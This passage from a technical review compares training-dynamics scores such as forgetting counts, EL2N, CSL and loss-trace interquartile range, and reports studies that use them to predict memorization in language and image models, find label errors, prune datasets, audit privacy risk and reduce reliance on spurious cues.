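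To test the checkpoint approximation, Nishida and colleagues repeated three stretches of training for the 70-million-parameter model and saved every step. The Spearman correlation between exact and approximate scores was 0.59 for steps 1,000–2,000, 0.81 for 10,000–11,000 and 0.95 for 100,000–101,000. The retraining used the same data with no texts left out, so the test doesn't establish that high-scoring texts matter more to the finished model. The score measures movement of the parameters rather than a change in any output, so it is not a form of self-influence or cross-influence.

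The ranking also depends on which checkpoint is used as the end of training. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, replacing the final checkpoint with the one at step 140,000 produced nearly the same ranking (correlation 0.997), while using step 30,000 gave a correlation of −0.55. Part of that reversal comes from the design of the comparison, because four of the five test intervals came after step 30,000, when training was already moving away from that checkpoint.

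In the same model, average scores peaked around step 40,000. Texts that moved the model away from its final parameters made up at most about 1% of the sample for most of the first 70,000 steps and 8–10% near the end. Early on, texts on science and computing were common among the lowest scorers. Later, they became more common among the highest scorers, while literature became more common among the lowest. The broad change over time appeared in most of the 18 runs, but the subjects of the top-scoring texts varied with model size. When Nishida and colleagues scored texts by their effect on the loss for a particular subject, as TracIn would, the shift from literature to science didn't consistently appear. The shift therefore describes the path of the parameters and is a weak basis for deciding which texts to train on at each stage.

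### Forgetting during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning may last several epochs, but a pretrained model learns so fast that there is still little training history to compute scores from. In *Influence Scores at Scale for Efficient Language Data Sampling*, Anand, Tan and Minakova (2023) fine-tuned a small BERT model on SNLI, a collection of about 549,000 sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other. When they checked each pair only when it came up in a batch, as Toneva and colleagues had done, too many pairs had no forgetting events. Checking the whole collection at regular intervals helped, but the result depended on the interval. About 26% more pairs had no forgetting events when they checked every 500 steps than every 50.

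A forgetting count from fine-tuning therefore means little unless one knows how often the code checked for forgetting. Frequent checks also take a lot of compute. Anand and colleagues checked every 50 steps for two epochs, which comes to about 170 forward passes per pair, while the whole ten-epoch training run needs the equivalent of about 30. They also averaged over three runs.

Fast learning also makes EL2N scores less useful later in training. By epoch 7, the scores of the easiest half of the pairs had a standard deviation of about 0.0001, while a single pair's score varied between runs by about 0.01. Reducing that noise to the size of the differences between pairs would require averaging around 10,000 runs. At epoch 2, the scores were more spread out and more useful.

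### Accuracy before memorization

Math problems can help separate solving from reciting, because a model can reach the right answer by different steps from those in its training data. In *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on two collections of worked problems, GSM8K and MATH. They count a training problem as memorized once the perplexity of its given solution falls to a threshold p. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so a value near 1 means the model predicts the solution's tokens with near certainty. This criterion is closer to verbatim reproduction than to a counterfactual score.

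The pre-memorization accuracy of a problem is the highest accuracy that the model reaches on it before memorizing the solution, or its current accuracy if that is lower. Suppose p is 1.2 and the model's record on one problem is:

| Epoch | Correct final answers | Perplexity of the given solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 60% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 100% | 1.05 |

The pre-memorization accuracy is 60%. The jump to 100% doesn't count, because by then the model can recite the solution.

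The average of this number over the training set closely matched accuracy on new problems. Across runs with different learning rates, lengths and amounts of data, it explained 94% and 95% of the variance in test accuracy for Llama on GSM8K and MATH, and 97% and 88% for Gemma. Kang and colleagues chose p to give the best fit to test accuracy, which inflates these figures somewhat. But values of p chosen on one to three runs also worked well on other runs with the same model and data.

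One test on individual problems measured whether the model still reached the right answer when its solution had to start with an unfamiliar phrase such as "We know that". Accuracy fell much more on problems with low pre-memorization accuracy, which is evidence that the model had learned those solutions by rote. The test did not compare pre-memorization accuracy with a score obtained by retraining. The natural choice for that comparison would be the C-score, since both are meant to measure how well a model does on a problem without having memorized it.

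### Predicting vulnerability from a partly trained model

In *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification*, Dentan, Buscaldi and colleagues (2024) predict which training examples are vulnerable to attack. They check their predictions against LiRA, an attack that trains many models on different subsets of the data and uses them to judge whether an example was in the target model's training set. An example counts as memorized if LiRA finds the model's output at least 55 times more likely with the example in the training set than without it. LiRA trains models with and without each example, so this is a comparison with retraining. Dentan and colleagues also found that LiRA scores were highly correlated with counterfactual memorization in their setting.

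One study fine-tuned three models of about 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice and ethics questions for one epoch, pausing training when the median loss had fallen by 95%, after 0.2 to 0.4 of the epoch. It then scored every example by its loss, by the gap between logits, and by how surprising its label was given the model's internal representation of the question. The three scores did about equally well. For Gemma on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the AUROC was 0.776 for the surprise score and 0.772 for the loss.

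At this point the model hasn't trained on most of the examples, so their losses are in effect held-out losses. This probably explains why the plain loss works as well as it does, and why a high loss indicates risk here even though it indicates a low risk of verbatim reproduction.

With its default threshold, the surprise score caught 65.8% of the memorized examples on average and wrongly flagged 23.3% of the others. In one setup only 2.8% of examples were memorized, so at those average rates about one flagged example in 13 would be memorized. The method is therefore better suited to a first screening than to a final decision. It takes about two thirds of an epoch, including the training up to the pause, while LiRA takes 100 epochs. The method did better on an image network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, where the pause came at epoch 4 of 300.

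### Predicting verbatim memorization before fine-tuning

In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) predict, before the target model has trained on any of the new data, which sequences it will memorize. They fine-tuned models for one epoch on a million sequences at a time and counted a sequence as memorized if the model, given 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly. They excluded sequences that the pretrained model could already complete. For each sequence they recorded how well it compresses, its loss under the pretrained model, how that loss varies between tokens, the gradient norm, and how far one gradient step on the sequence lowers its own loss. They trained a classifier on one fine-tuning run to predict memorization from these values, then used it to rank new data.

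The results for Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters were:

| Data | Sequences memorized | AUROC, loss only | AUROC, all features | Memorized sequences found in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb (web pages) | 0.015% | 0.962 | 0.997 | 94.6% |
| PG-19 (books) | 0.053% | 0.995 | 0.999 | 97.9% |
| OpenWebMath | 0.31% | 0.927 | 0.983 | 73.5% |
| The Stack (code) | 2.56% | 0.897 | 0.944 | 32.8% |
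| WildChat (chatbot conversations) | 4.09% | 0.865 | 0.900 | 7.2% |
| Enron (emails) | 4.59% | 0.970 | 0.985 | – |

The last column comes from a separate set of one million sequences. Its figures are low partly because memorization is common. If 4% of sequences are memorized, the top 1% can contain at most a quarter of them. On FineWeb, where memorization is much rarer, the top 1% contains nearly all the memorized sequences, but only about one in 70 of the sequences in it is memorized.

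Predicting memorization before fine-tuning doesn't save much compute, but it lets the developer inspect private data before any model learns it. Measuring the effect of a gradient step takes a forward pass, a backward pass and another forward pass, which together use about as much compute as four forward passes. Fine-tuning for one epoch takes the equivalent of about three, and testing whether the model reproduces a sequence takes one more. Predicting from the loss alone takes a single forward pass and loses little accuracy on most of the collections.

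The classifier also worked on models it wasn't trained on. Averaged over the six collections, its AUROC was 0.924 when it was trained on one of the Pythia, Qwen and Llama families and tested on another, compared with 0.964 within one family. Transfer from a small model to a much larger one was harder. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model memorized 93–95% of the sequences that the 0.5-billion-parameter version did, along with many others. A classifier trained on the small model had an AUROC of 0.965 for the large one on FineWeb but only 0.734 on WildChat.

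Borkar and colleagues then removed the top-ranked 10% of sequences and fine-tuned Qwen again. The memorization rate fell from 3.72% to 1.87% on The Stack, from 4.87% to 2.90% on WildChat, and almost to zero on the other three collections they tested. Removing a random 10% changed the rate by at most 7% in relative terms. This confirms that the ranking finds sequences that the model is at risk of reproducing verbatim. A test of counterfactual memorization would also check whether the retrained model can still complete the removed sequences.

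Borkar and colleagues compared memorized sequences with others that had similar starting losses and responded similarly to a gradient step. The memorized ones usually shared far more phrases with the rest of the fine-tuning data. In one group from OpenWebMath, the median number of repeated eight-token phrases was about 4,700 for memorized sequences and 35 for the others. Like the near-copied records of Meeus and colleagues, some of these memorized sequences may have low counterfactual scores even though the model can recite them, because it could probably learn them from the rest of the data.

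## Using the rankings to find label errors, prune data and audit privacy

Most people who rank training examples act on only one end of the list, for example by correcting labels or deleting records. A correlation over the whole list can therefore understate or overstate how useful a score is to them. A score that puts the most memorized tenth of the examples first but otherwise orders them at random has a Spearman correlation with memorization of only 0.27, yet it identifies that tenth perfectly. A score that orders every example correctly except for putting the most memorized 1% last has a correlation of 0.94, but it is useless for finding that 1%.

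Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a milder case from language models in *When Data Selection Pays for Itself*. Gradient scores 40 training steps out of date had a Spearman correlation of 0.952 to 0.991 with fresh scores, but their top tenth missed 10 to 22% of the examples in the fresh scores' top tenth.

### Label errors

Ravikumar and colleagues changed between 1% and 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to random other classes, trained ResNet-18 for 200 epochs and ranked the images by CSL. The table gives the AUROC for finding the changed labels:

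| Method | CIFAR-10, 1% wrong | CIFAR-10, 10% wrong | CIFAR-100, 1% wrong | CIFAR-100, 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSL | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.990 |
| Input-loss curvature | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.986 | 0.989 |
| Second-split forgetting | 0.963 | 0.936 | 0.892 | 0.866 |
| Confident learning | 0.865 | 0.855 | 0.872 | 0.854 |
| Final probability of the label | 0.878 | 0.653 | 0.726 | 0.688 |
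| Learning time (first correct) | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.526 | 0.520 |

Confident learning compares each label with the predictions of models trained on other parts of the data, so it requires several models. CSL did best throughout, but its lead over curvature on CIFAR-100 with 10% wrong labels is smaller than the uncertainty in curvature's result. A better reason to use CSL is that it takes much less compute. Garg and colleagues claim only that curvature can find problem examples that other methods miss, not that it is the best way to find label errors.

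Learning time did no better than guessing at finding wrong labels, with AUROCs near 0.5. This is surprising because networks usually fit wrong labels late. If a network predicted correct labels in half of the epochs and wrong labels in 5%, independently in each epoch, learning time would have an AUROC of about 0.93. The poor results may therefore come from this particular implementation rather than a general weakness of learning time.

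When wrong labels are rare, even a ranking with an AUROC of 0.985 can lead to a lot of wasted checking. Suppose 500 of 50,000 images are mislabelled. If the scores of both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, only about 325 of the 500 highest-ranked images would be mislabelled. Other distributions could be far worse. If 2% of the correctly labelled images ranked above every mislabelled one and the rest ranked below, the AUROC would still be 0.98, but someone checking from the top would go through 990 images before finding an error. Precision among the first few hundred images is a more useful measure for finding label errors.

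Randomly flipped labels are also unusually easy to find. A random flip might label a cat as a truck, which no other picture of a cat supports. Human annotators mostly confuse similar classes and tend to repeat their mistakes. If they label most pictures of one dog breed as wolves, the network learns the wrong label early because those pictures support one another, and their CSL stays low.

*On information captured by neural networks* (2023) compares random flips with pair noise, in which all of a class's mislabeled examples get the same wrong label. It scores each example by the distance between its gradient and the gradient that a second network predicts for it. With 40% of CIFAR-10's labels wrong, this score separated right from wrong labels perfectly under random flips, but less cleanly under pair noise. Random flips spread a class's wrong labels over the nine other classes, at about 4%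 of the class each, while pair noise gives 40% of the class the same wrong label. CSL would probably also work less well under pair noise.

A high score also cannot distinguish a wrong label from a rare but correct one, because in both cases the other examples do little to help the network predict the label. Thousands of CIFAR-100 images have high memorization scores with their original labels, and it is very unlikely that most of them are mislabelled. A person should review the highest-scoring examples before any are deleted, because automatic deletion would remove unusual examples that the network can learn only by training on them. Second-split forgetting, which separates mislabelled examples from rare ones, might help sort the flagged images, even though it was worse than CSL at flagging them.

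### Duplicates with conflicting labels

Ravikumar and colleagues also inserted 250 duplicates into each dataset and used the same scores to look for them. CSL had an AUROC of 0.982 on CIFAR-10 and 0.989 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.954 and 0.964 for curvature.

The description of the experiment omits the duplicates' labels, and the result means little without them. Copies with the same label should have unusually low losses, whereas copies with conflicting labels should have unusually high ones.

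The other results suggest that the labels conflicted. Ranking images by the probability the finished network gave their labels, lowest first, had an AUROC of 0.924 on CIFAR-10. If the copies had shared a label, the network would have trained on the image twice per epoch and should have been more confident than usual. The duplicates that CSL found in the unmodified CIFAR-100 also included conflicting labels, such as "crab" and "spider". The experiment is therefore probably another test of whether CSL can find conflicting labels. CSL may rank copies with matching labels among the easiest images, so removing them requires a different method, such as comparing the images' embeddings.

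### Choosing which examples to keep

Data pruning tries to train an equally good model on fewer examples, so the natural test of a score is the accuracy of a model trained on the examples it selects. Sorscher and colleagues ran this test on ImageNet, keeping the highest-scoring images under each of eight scores that use labels, including EL2N, forgetting counts, memorization scores and influence scores from retraining. Most of the scores beat random selection, but only a few matched the accuracy of training on the full dataset with about 80% of the images. Memorization scores did particularly well.

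EL2N, memorization and one other score had rank correlations above 0.7 with one another, but accuracy after pruning differed markedly across the eight scores. Pruning by any of the eight also made the class sizes more unequal, which lowered accuracy, so Sorscher and colleagues partly rebalanced the classes in every ImageNet experiment.

A pruning score can work well without estimating memorization. Sorscher and colleagues grouped the images by their embeddings in a pretrained network and scored each image by its distance from the center of its group. This requires no labels and far less compute than retraining. Keeping the images farthest from their group's center worked at least as well as keeping the most memorized ones until only 70–80% of the data remained.

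Keeping hard examples can make a model worse when data are scarce. Sorscher and colleagues analyzed a linear classifier trained on labels from another linear classifier. Keeping the examples closest to the true boundary was best when there were many examples per parameter. When there were few, it was worse than choosing at random, and keeping the easiest examples was better. Hard examples refine the boundary's position, which helps only once the model has learned the rough position from easy ones. The same reversal occurred when ResNet-18 was trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 selected using EL2N.

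The same theory predicts how an inaccurate score limits pruning. If the scoring classifier is 10° away from the true one, pruning a very large dataset to less than 24% of its size brings no further benefit. At 20°, the limit is 46%. On a collection of house-number photographs, EL2N hit such a limit when it was computed from a network trained for four epochs, but not from one trained for 40. Saving compute on the score can therefore restrict how much data one can discard. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that pruning by scores is generally unsuitable for keeping 30% of the data or less.

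Label noise is another reason not to keep only the hardest examples. If 1% of the labels are wrong and a score places nearly all of them in the hardest tenth, keeping only that tenth raises the share of wrong labels to almost 10%. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels wrong, and found that the average gradients of mislabelled and clean examples had a strongly negative cosine similarity in each layer. Training on the wrong labels evidently undid part of what the network learned from the right ones. TAKE, the distillation method, avoids this by favoring examples with small gradients.

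Scoring examples one at a time also misses redundancy. Suppose a dataset has only two pictures of a rare bird, and they are nearly identical. Removing either one changes little, so both have low memorization scores, and a rule that keeps high-scoring examples discards both. If the bird is hard to learn, CSL might be high for both, and the same rule would then keep two pictures when one would be enough. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025), a survey of pruning methods, contrasts such scores with methods that evaluate whole subsets and favor those that cover the data without repetition.

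### Paying for the score

A pruning score usually requires training on the full dataset first. As *Effective Data Pruning through Score Extrapolation* (2025) points out, developers often train a large model only once, so the scoring run can take more compute than pruning saves. If later runs use 80% of the data for the same number of epochs, each saves a fifth of a full run. A score that takes one full run to compute then needs five later runs to recover that compute, while CSG and SGAL, which take 0.1–0.3 of a run, need one or two. To reduce the compute for scoring, the 2025 paper scores a small subset and estimates the other scores from similar examples.

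Pruning during training also saves compute. According to *RCAP* (2026), dynamic methods use losses that the run already produces to choose a new subset of the data for each epoch, and they lose almost no average accuracy even at high pruning rates. However, they don't leave a smaller dataset that others can use.

Scoring can also stop before training ends. *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (2025) proposes a score called DUAL, which at epoch 30 already had a Spearman correlation of about 0.95 with its average over runs. Pruning with DUAL gave better accuracy than pruning with AUM and two other training-dynamics scores that also stopped at epoch 30. But DUAL was paired with a new sampling method that also worked well with EL2N, so some of the improvement may come from the sampling.

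For language models, Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, fixed the total compute for choosing fine-tuning data and training on it. They trained more than 600 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and tested them on three benchmarks. The methods differ greatly in the compute they take for each candidate example:

| Selection method | Forward passes per candidate |
|---|---|
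| Matching words with the target task | Almost none |
| Comparing embeddings from a small model | Very few |
| Perplexity under a language model | About 1 |
| Gradient product with the target task | About 3 |

Computing a gradient product for an example takes about as much compute as training on it, so scoring a whole collection and then training on the selected 5% takes 1.05 times as much compute as training on the whole collection for one epoch. If the scoring model is a tenth of the size, the total falls to 0.15 times. From fitted curves, Yin and Rush estimate that gradient selection is worthwhile only when the trained model is about ten times larger than the model that selects the data, and perplexity selection only when it is about five times larger. Otherwise, selecting data by matching words or embeddings gave better results for the same total compute.

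When only training compute is held equal, the ranking changes, and Luo and colleagues note that methods needing more compute to select data come out ahead in the same study. Both comparisons are valid. Holding training compute equal tests whether the selected data are better, while holding total compute equal tests whether the improvement justifies the compute spent finding them. Reusing gradients can also change the ranking. When one set of gradients from a 7-billion-parameter model was used for several target tasks, gradient selection matched the best alternatives at ten tasks and beat them at 20.

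Luo and colleagues also describe an experiment in which RDS+, a method that compares a model's internal representations, made up for its extra compute over random selection only once it selected about 326,000 examples. But the advantage over random selection can shrink as the selected set grows, as it did for versions of LESS, the gradient method that Yin and Rush tested, in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026). Selection can save compute even in pretraining. MATES, which updates a small influence model as training proceeds, matched random selection on a one-billion-parameter model using 43.3% of the compute, including the compute for selection.

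These comparisons concern relevance to a target task, a form of cross-influence, and Yin and Rush didn't test CSL or forgetting counts. The results are more a reason for caution about compute-heavy scores than evidence for scores from loss histories.

The best score can also depend on whether the goal is to remove bad examples or keep good ones. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) tested this on data for a reward model, which learns to predict which of two summaries people prefer. Removing the 10% of examples that influence functions rated most harmful raised accuracy by at most 1.5%, which wasn't statistically significant. Gradient similarity, which takes less compute, was about as good as random choice at finding harmful examples, but better than influence functions at finding helpful ones. Removing the 30% it rated most helpful reduced the reward model's accuracy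 to chance, while removing the 30% that influence functions rated most helpful left it at roughly 56%.

### Loss traces and privacy

LiRA and other strong membership inference attacks, which test whether a record was in the training set, train many extra models, called shadow models. Pollock, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods*, try to predict which records such attacks would expose from the original run alone. Their score is the interquartile range of a record's losses over the epochs:

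LT-IQR = (75th percentile of the losses) − (25th percentile of the losses).

LT-IQR is large when the loss was high for a substantial part of training and low for another, as happens when a network memorizes an unusual example midway. For the four made-up examples, LT-IQR is 0.08 (easy), 1.27 (rare), 2.42 (mislabelled) and 0.85 (unstable), so it ranks them in the same order as CSL.

For examples that the network never learns, CSL is large and LT-IQR is small. LT-IQR is the better guide here, because an attacker has little to detect. But LT-IQR can miss examples that the network memorizes late in training. If the loss on an example is 4 for the first 160 of 200 epochs and zero from then on, both percentiles are 4 and the score is zero.

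This hardly mattered in the experiments. On CIFAR-10, 92% of the 250 records with the highest LT-IQR were vulnerable, as were 91% of the 250 with the highest average loss, which is CSL divided by the number of epochs. The networks fitted more than 99% of their training data, so there were few unlearned examples on which the two scores would differ. Of the 250 records with the highest final loss, only 21% were vulnerable.

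Pollock and colleagues had trained the network on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. They counted a record as vulnerable if LiRA, with 256 shadow models, identified it at a threshold that wrongly flags only one in 1,000 records from outside the training set. By this test, 2,435 records were vulnerable:

| Records flagged by LT-IQR | Flagged records that are vulnerable | Vulnerable records found |
|---|---|---|
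| Top 1% (250) | 92% | 9% |
| Top 3% (750) | 83% | 26% |
| Top 5% (1,250) | 76% | 39% |

A list of 250 can contain at most 10% of the vulnerable records, so 9% is close to the maximum. At 5%, the maximum is 51%, and the score falls well short of it.

Attacks with only a few shadow models are the obvious competitors. For this comparison, Pollock and colleagues counted a record as vulnerable if any of three full-scale attacks exposed it:

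| Method | Shadow models | Precision, top 1% | Precision, top 5% | Precision, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LT-IQR | 0 | 93% | 77% | 62% |
| RMIA | 2 | 96% | 80% | 62% |
| Attack R | 8 | 74% | 90% | 75% |
| LiRA | 16 | 99% | 92% | 76% |

LT-IQR finds vulnerable records about as well as an attack that trains two extra models. It beats Attack R with eight models in the top 1% of the ranking, but not further down. The comparison somewhat favors the attacks, because larger versions of the same attacks determine which records count as vulnerable.

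Collecting the losses that training already computes added no measurable time. The main experiments instead used losses recomputed on undistorted images after each epoch, which takes roughly 20% longer in Pollock and colleagues' timings. This extra time is still very small compared with the time needed to train even one shadow model.

High precision among the top-scoring records is enough for someone who wants a few examples of leakage, but in an audit the missed records matter too. Deleting the 1,250 records with the highest scores would remove about 950 vulnerable ones and leave nearly 1,500 in the training set. The developer might then release the model, believing the problem was solved. According to earlier work that Pollock and colleagues cite, deletion lowers the overall risk but makes some of the remaining records more vulnerable, so the developer would need to score the data again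 after each round.

Flagging the top 20% finds about 90% of the vulnerable records but also produces many false alarms. Running the full attack on just those 5,000 records would save little, because nearly all the compute goes into training shadow models, and each model is used for every record.

LT-IQR also has no natural threshold, so it ranks the records but doesn't show how many are vulnerable. Pollock and colleagues suggest that its average might measure a whole model's risk, since it was higher on datasets where LiRA succeeded more often. But among their three CIFAR-10 networks, ResNet-20 had the highest average and was the least vulnerable. LiRA found 5.4% of its training records, compared with 8.6% and 9.7% for the other two. Like CSL, LT-IQR seems better suited to comparing records within a model than to comparing models.

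### Reducing reliance on spurious cues

A classifier may rely on a cue that usually accompanies the right answer but has nothing to do with it. In Waterbirds, a standard benchmark, most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land, so a network can classify most images correctly from the background but fail on the exceptions. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any combination of bird type and background.

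Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, argue that single scores such as CSL and EL2N mostly reflect the cue. A network learns the background before it learns the birds, so an unusual bird in front of the usual background can have a low loss, while an ordinary bird in front of the wrong one has a high loss. They prove a version of this for a simplified network when

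b(2a − 1) > c,

where a is the share of examples in which the cue agrees with the label, b is the strength of the cue and c is the strength of the real feature. If a is 0.95, the cue has to be only about 11% stronger than the real feature. Early in training, the loss is then below ln 2, the value for a coin flip, on every example with the usual cue and above ln 2 on every exception. The theorem doesn't cover the rest of the run, so its relevance to a loss summed over all of training rests on experiments.

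The solution is to compute CSL twice, with two networks. The first trains with extra weight on the examples that have the lowest losses, which pushes it towards relying on the cue. The second then trains with the first network's log-probabilities added to its own outputs. If the first network gives an image's label a probability of 0.95, the second starts with a loss of 0.05 on that image and has little to learn from it. If that probability is 0.05, the loss starts at 3.0, and the second network has to use something other than the background to reduce it. The average loss measures how hard the cue is under the first network and how hard the bird is under the second.

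To choose a tenth of the data, Fazla and Hashemi start with images whose cue is misleading or weak, and fill any remaining places from the others according to the second score. They call the method TCSL-CS. The table gives worst-group accuracy, in percent, on four image collections with known spurious cues:

| Training data | Waterbirds | cMNIST | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 81.2 | 56.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
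| Random 10% | 62.2 | 1.8 | 66.0 | 51.1 |
| Highest 10% by EL2N | 88.1 | 52.7 | 35.2 | 28.5 |
| 10% by TCSL-CS | 91.9 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 84.3 |
| 10%, balanced using known groups | 92.7 | 71.7 | 70.1 | 84.0 |

TCSL-CS beat training on all the data in all four cases, without information on which images had the misleading cue. EL2N's results varied widely. It did well on Waterbirds, presumably because it scored birds in front of the wrong background highest, and those were the images needed for training. The improvement on Waterbirds came with a drop in average accuracy, from 98.0% with all the data to 92.8% with the selected tenth.

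The main comparison omits selection by ordinary CSL, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of splitting the score in two. Fazla and Hashemi provide more direct evidence by computing CSL on pictures with the background removed. For the 100 images with the hardest birds, the resulting scores had a cosine similarity of 0.918 with the second score, but positive scores within a top group can have a similarity that high even if they rank the images differently.

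The method also assumes that the spurious cue is easier to learn than the real feature. If the bird were easier to recognize than the background, the first network would learn the bird, and the second would learn to rely on whatever was left.
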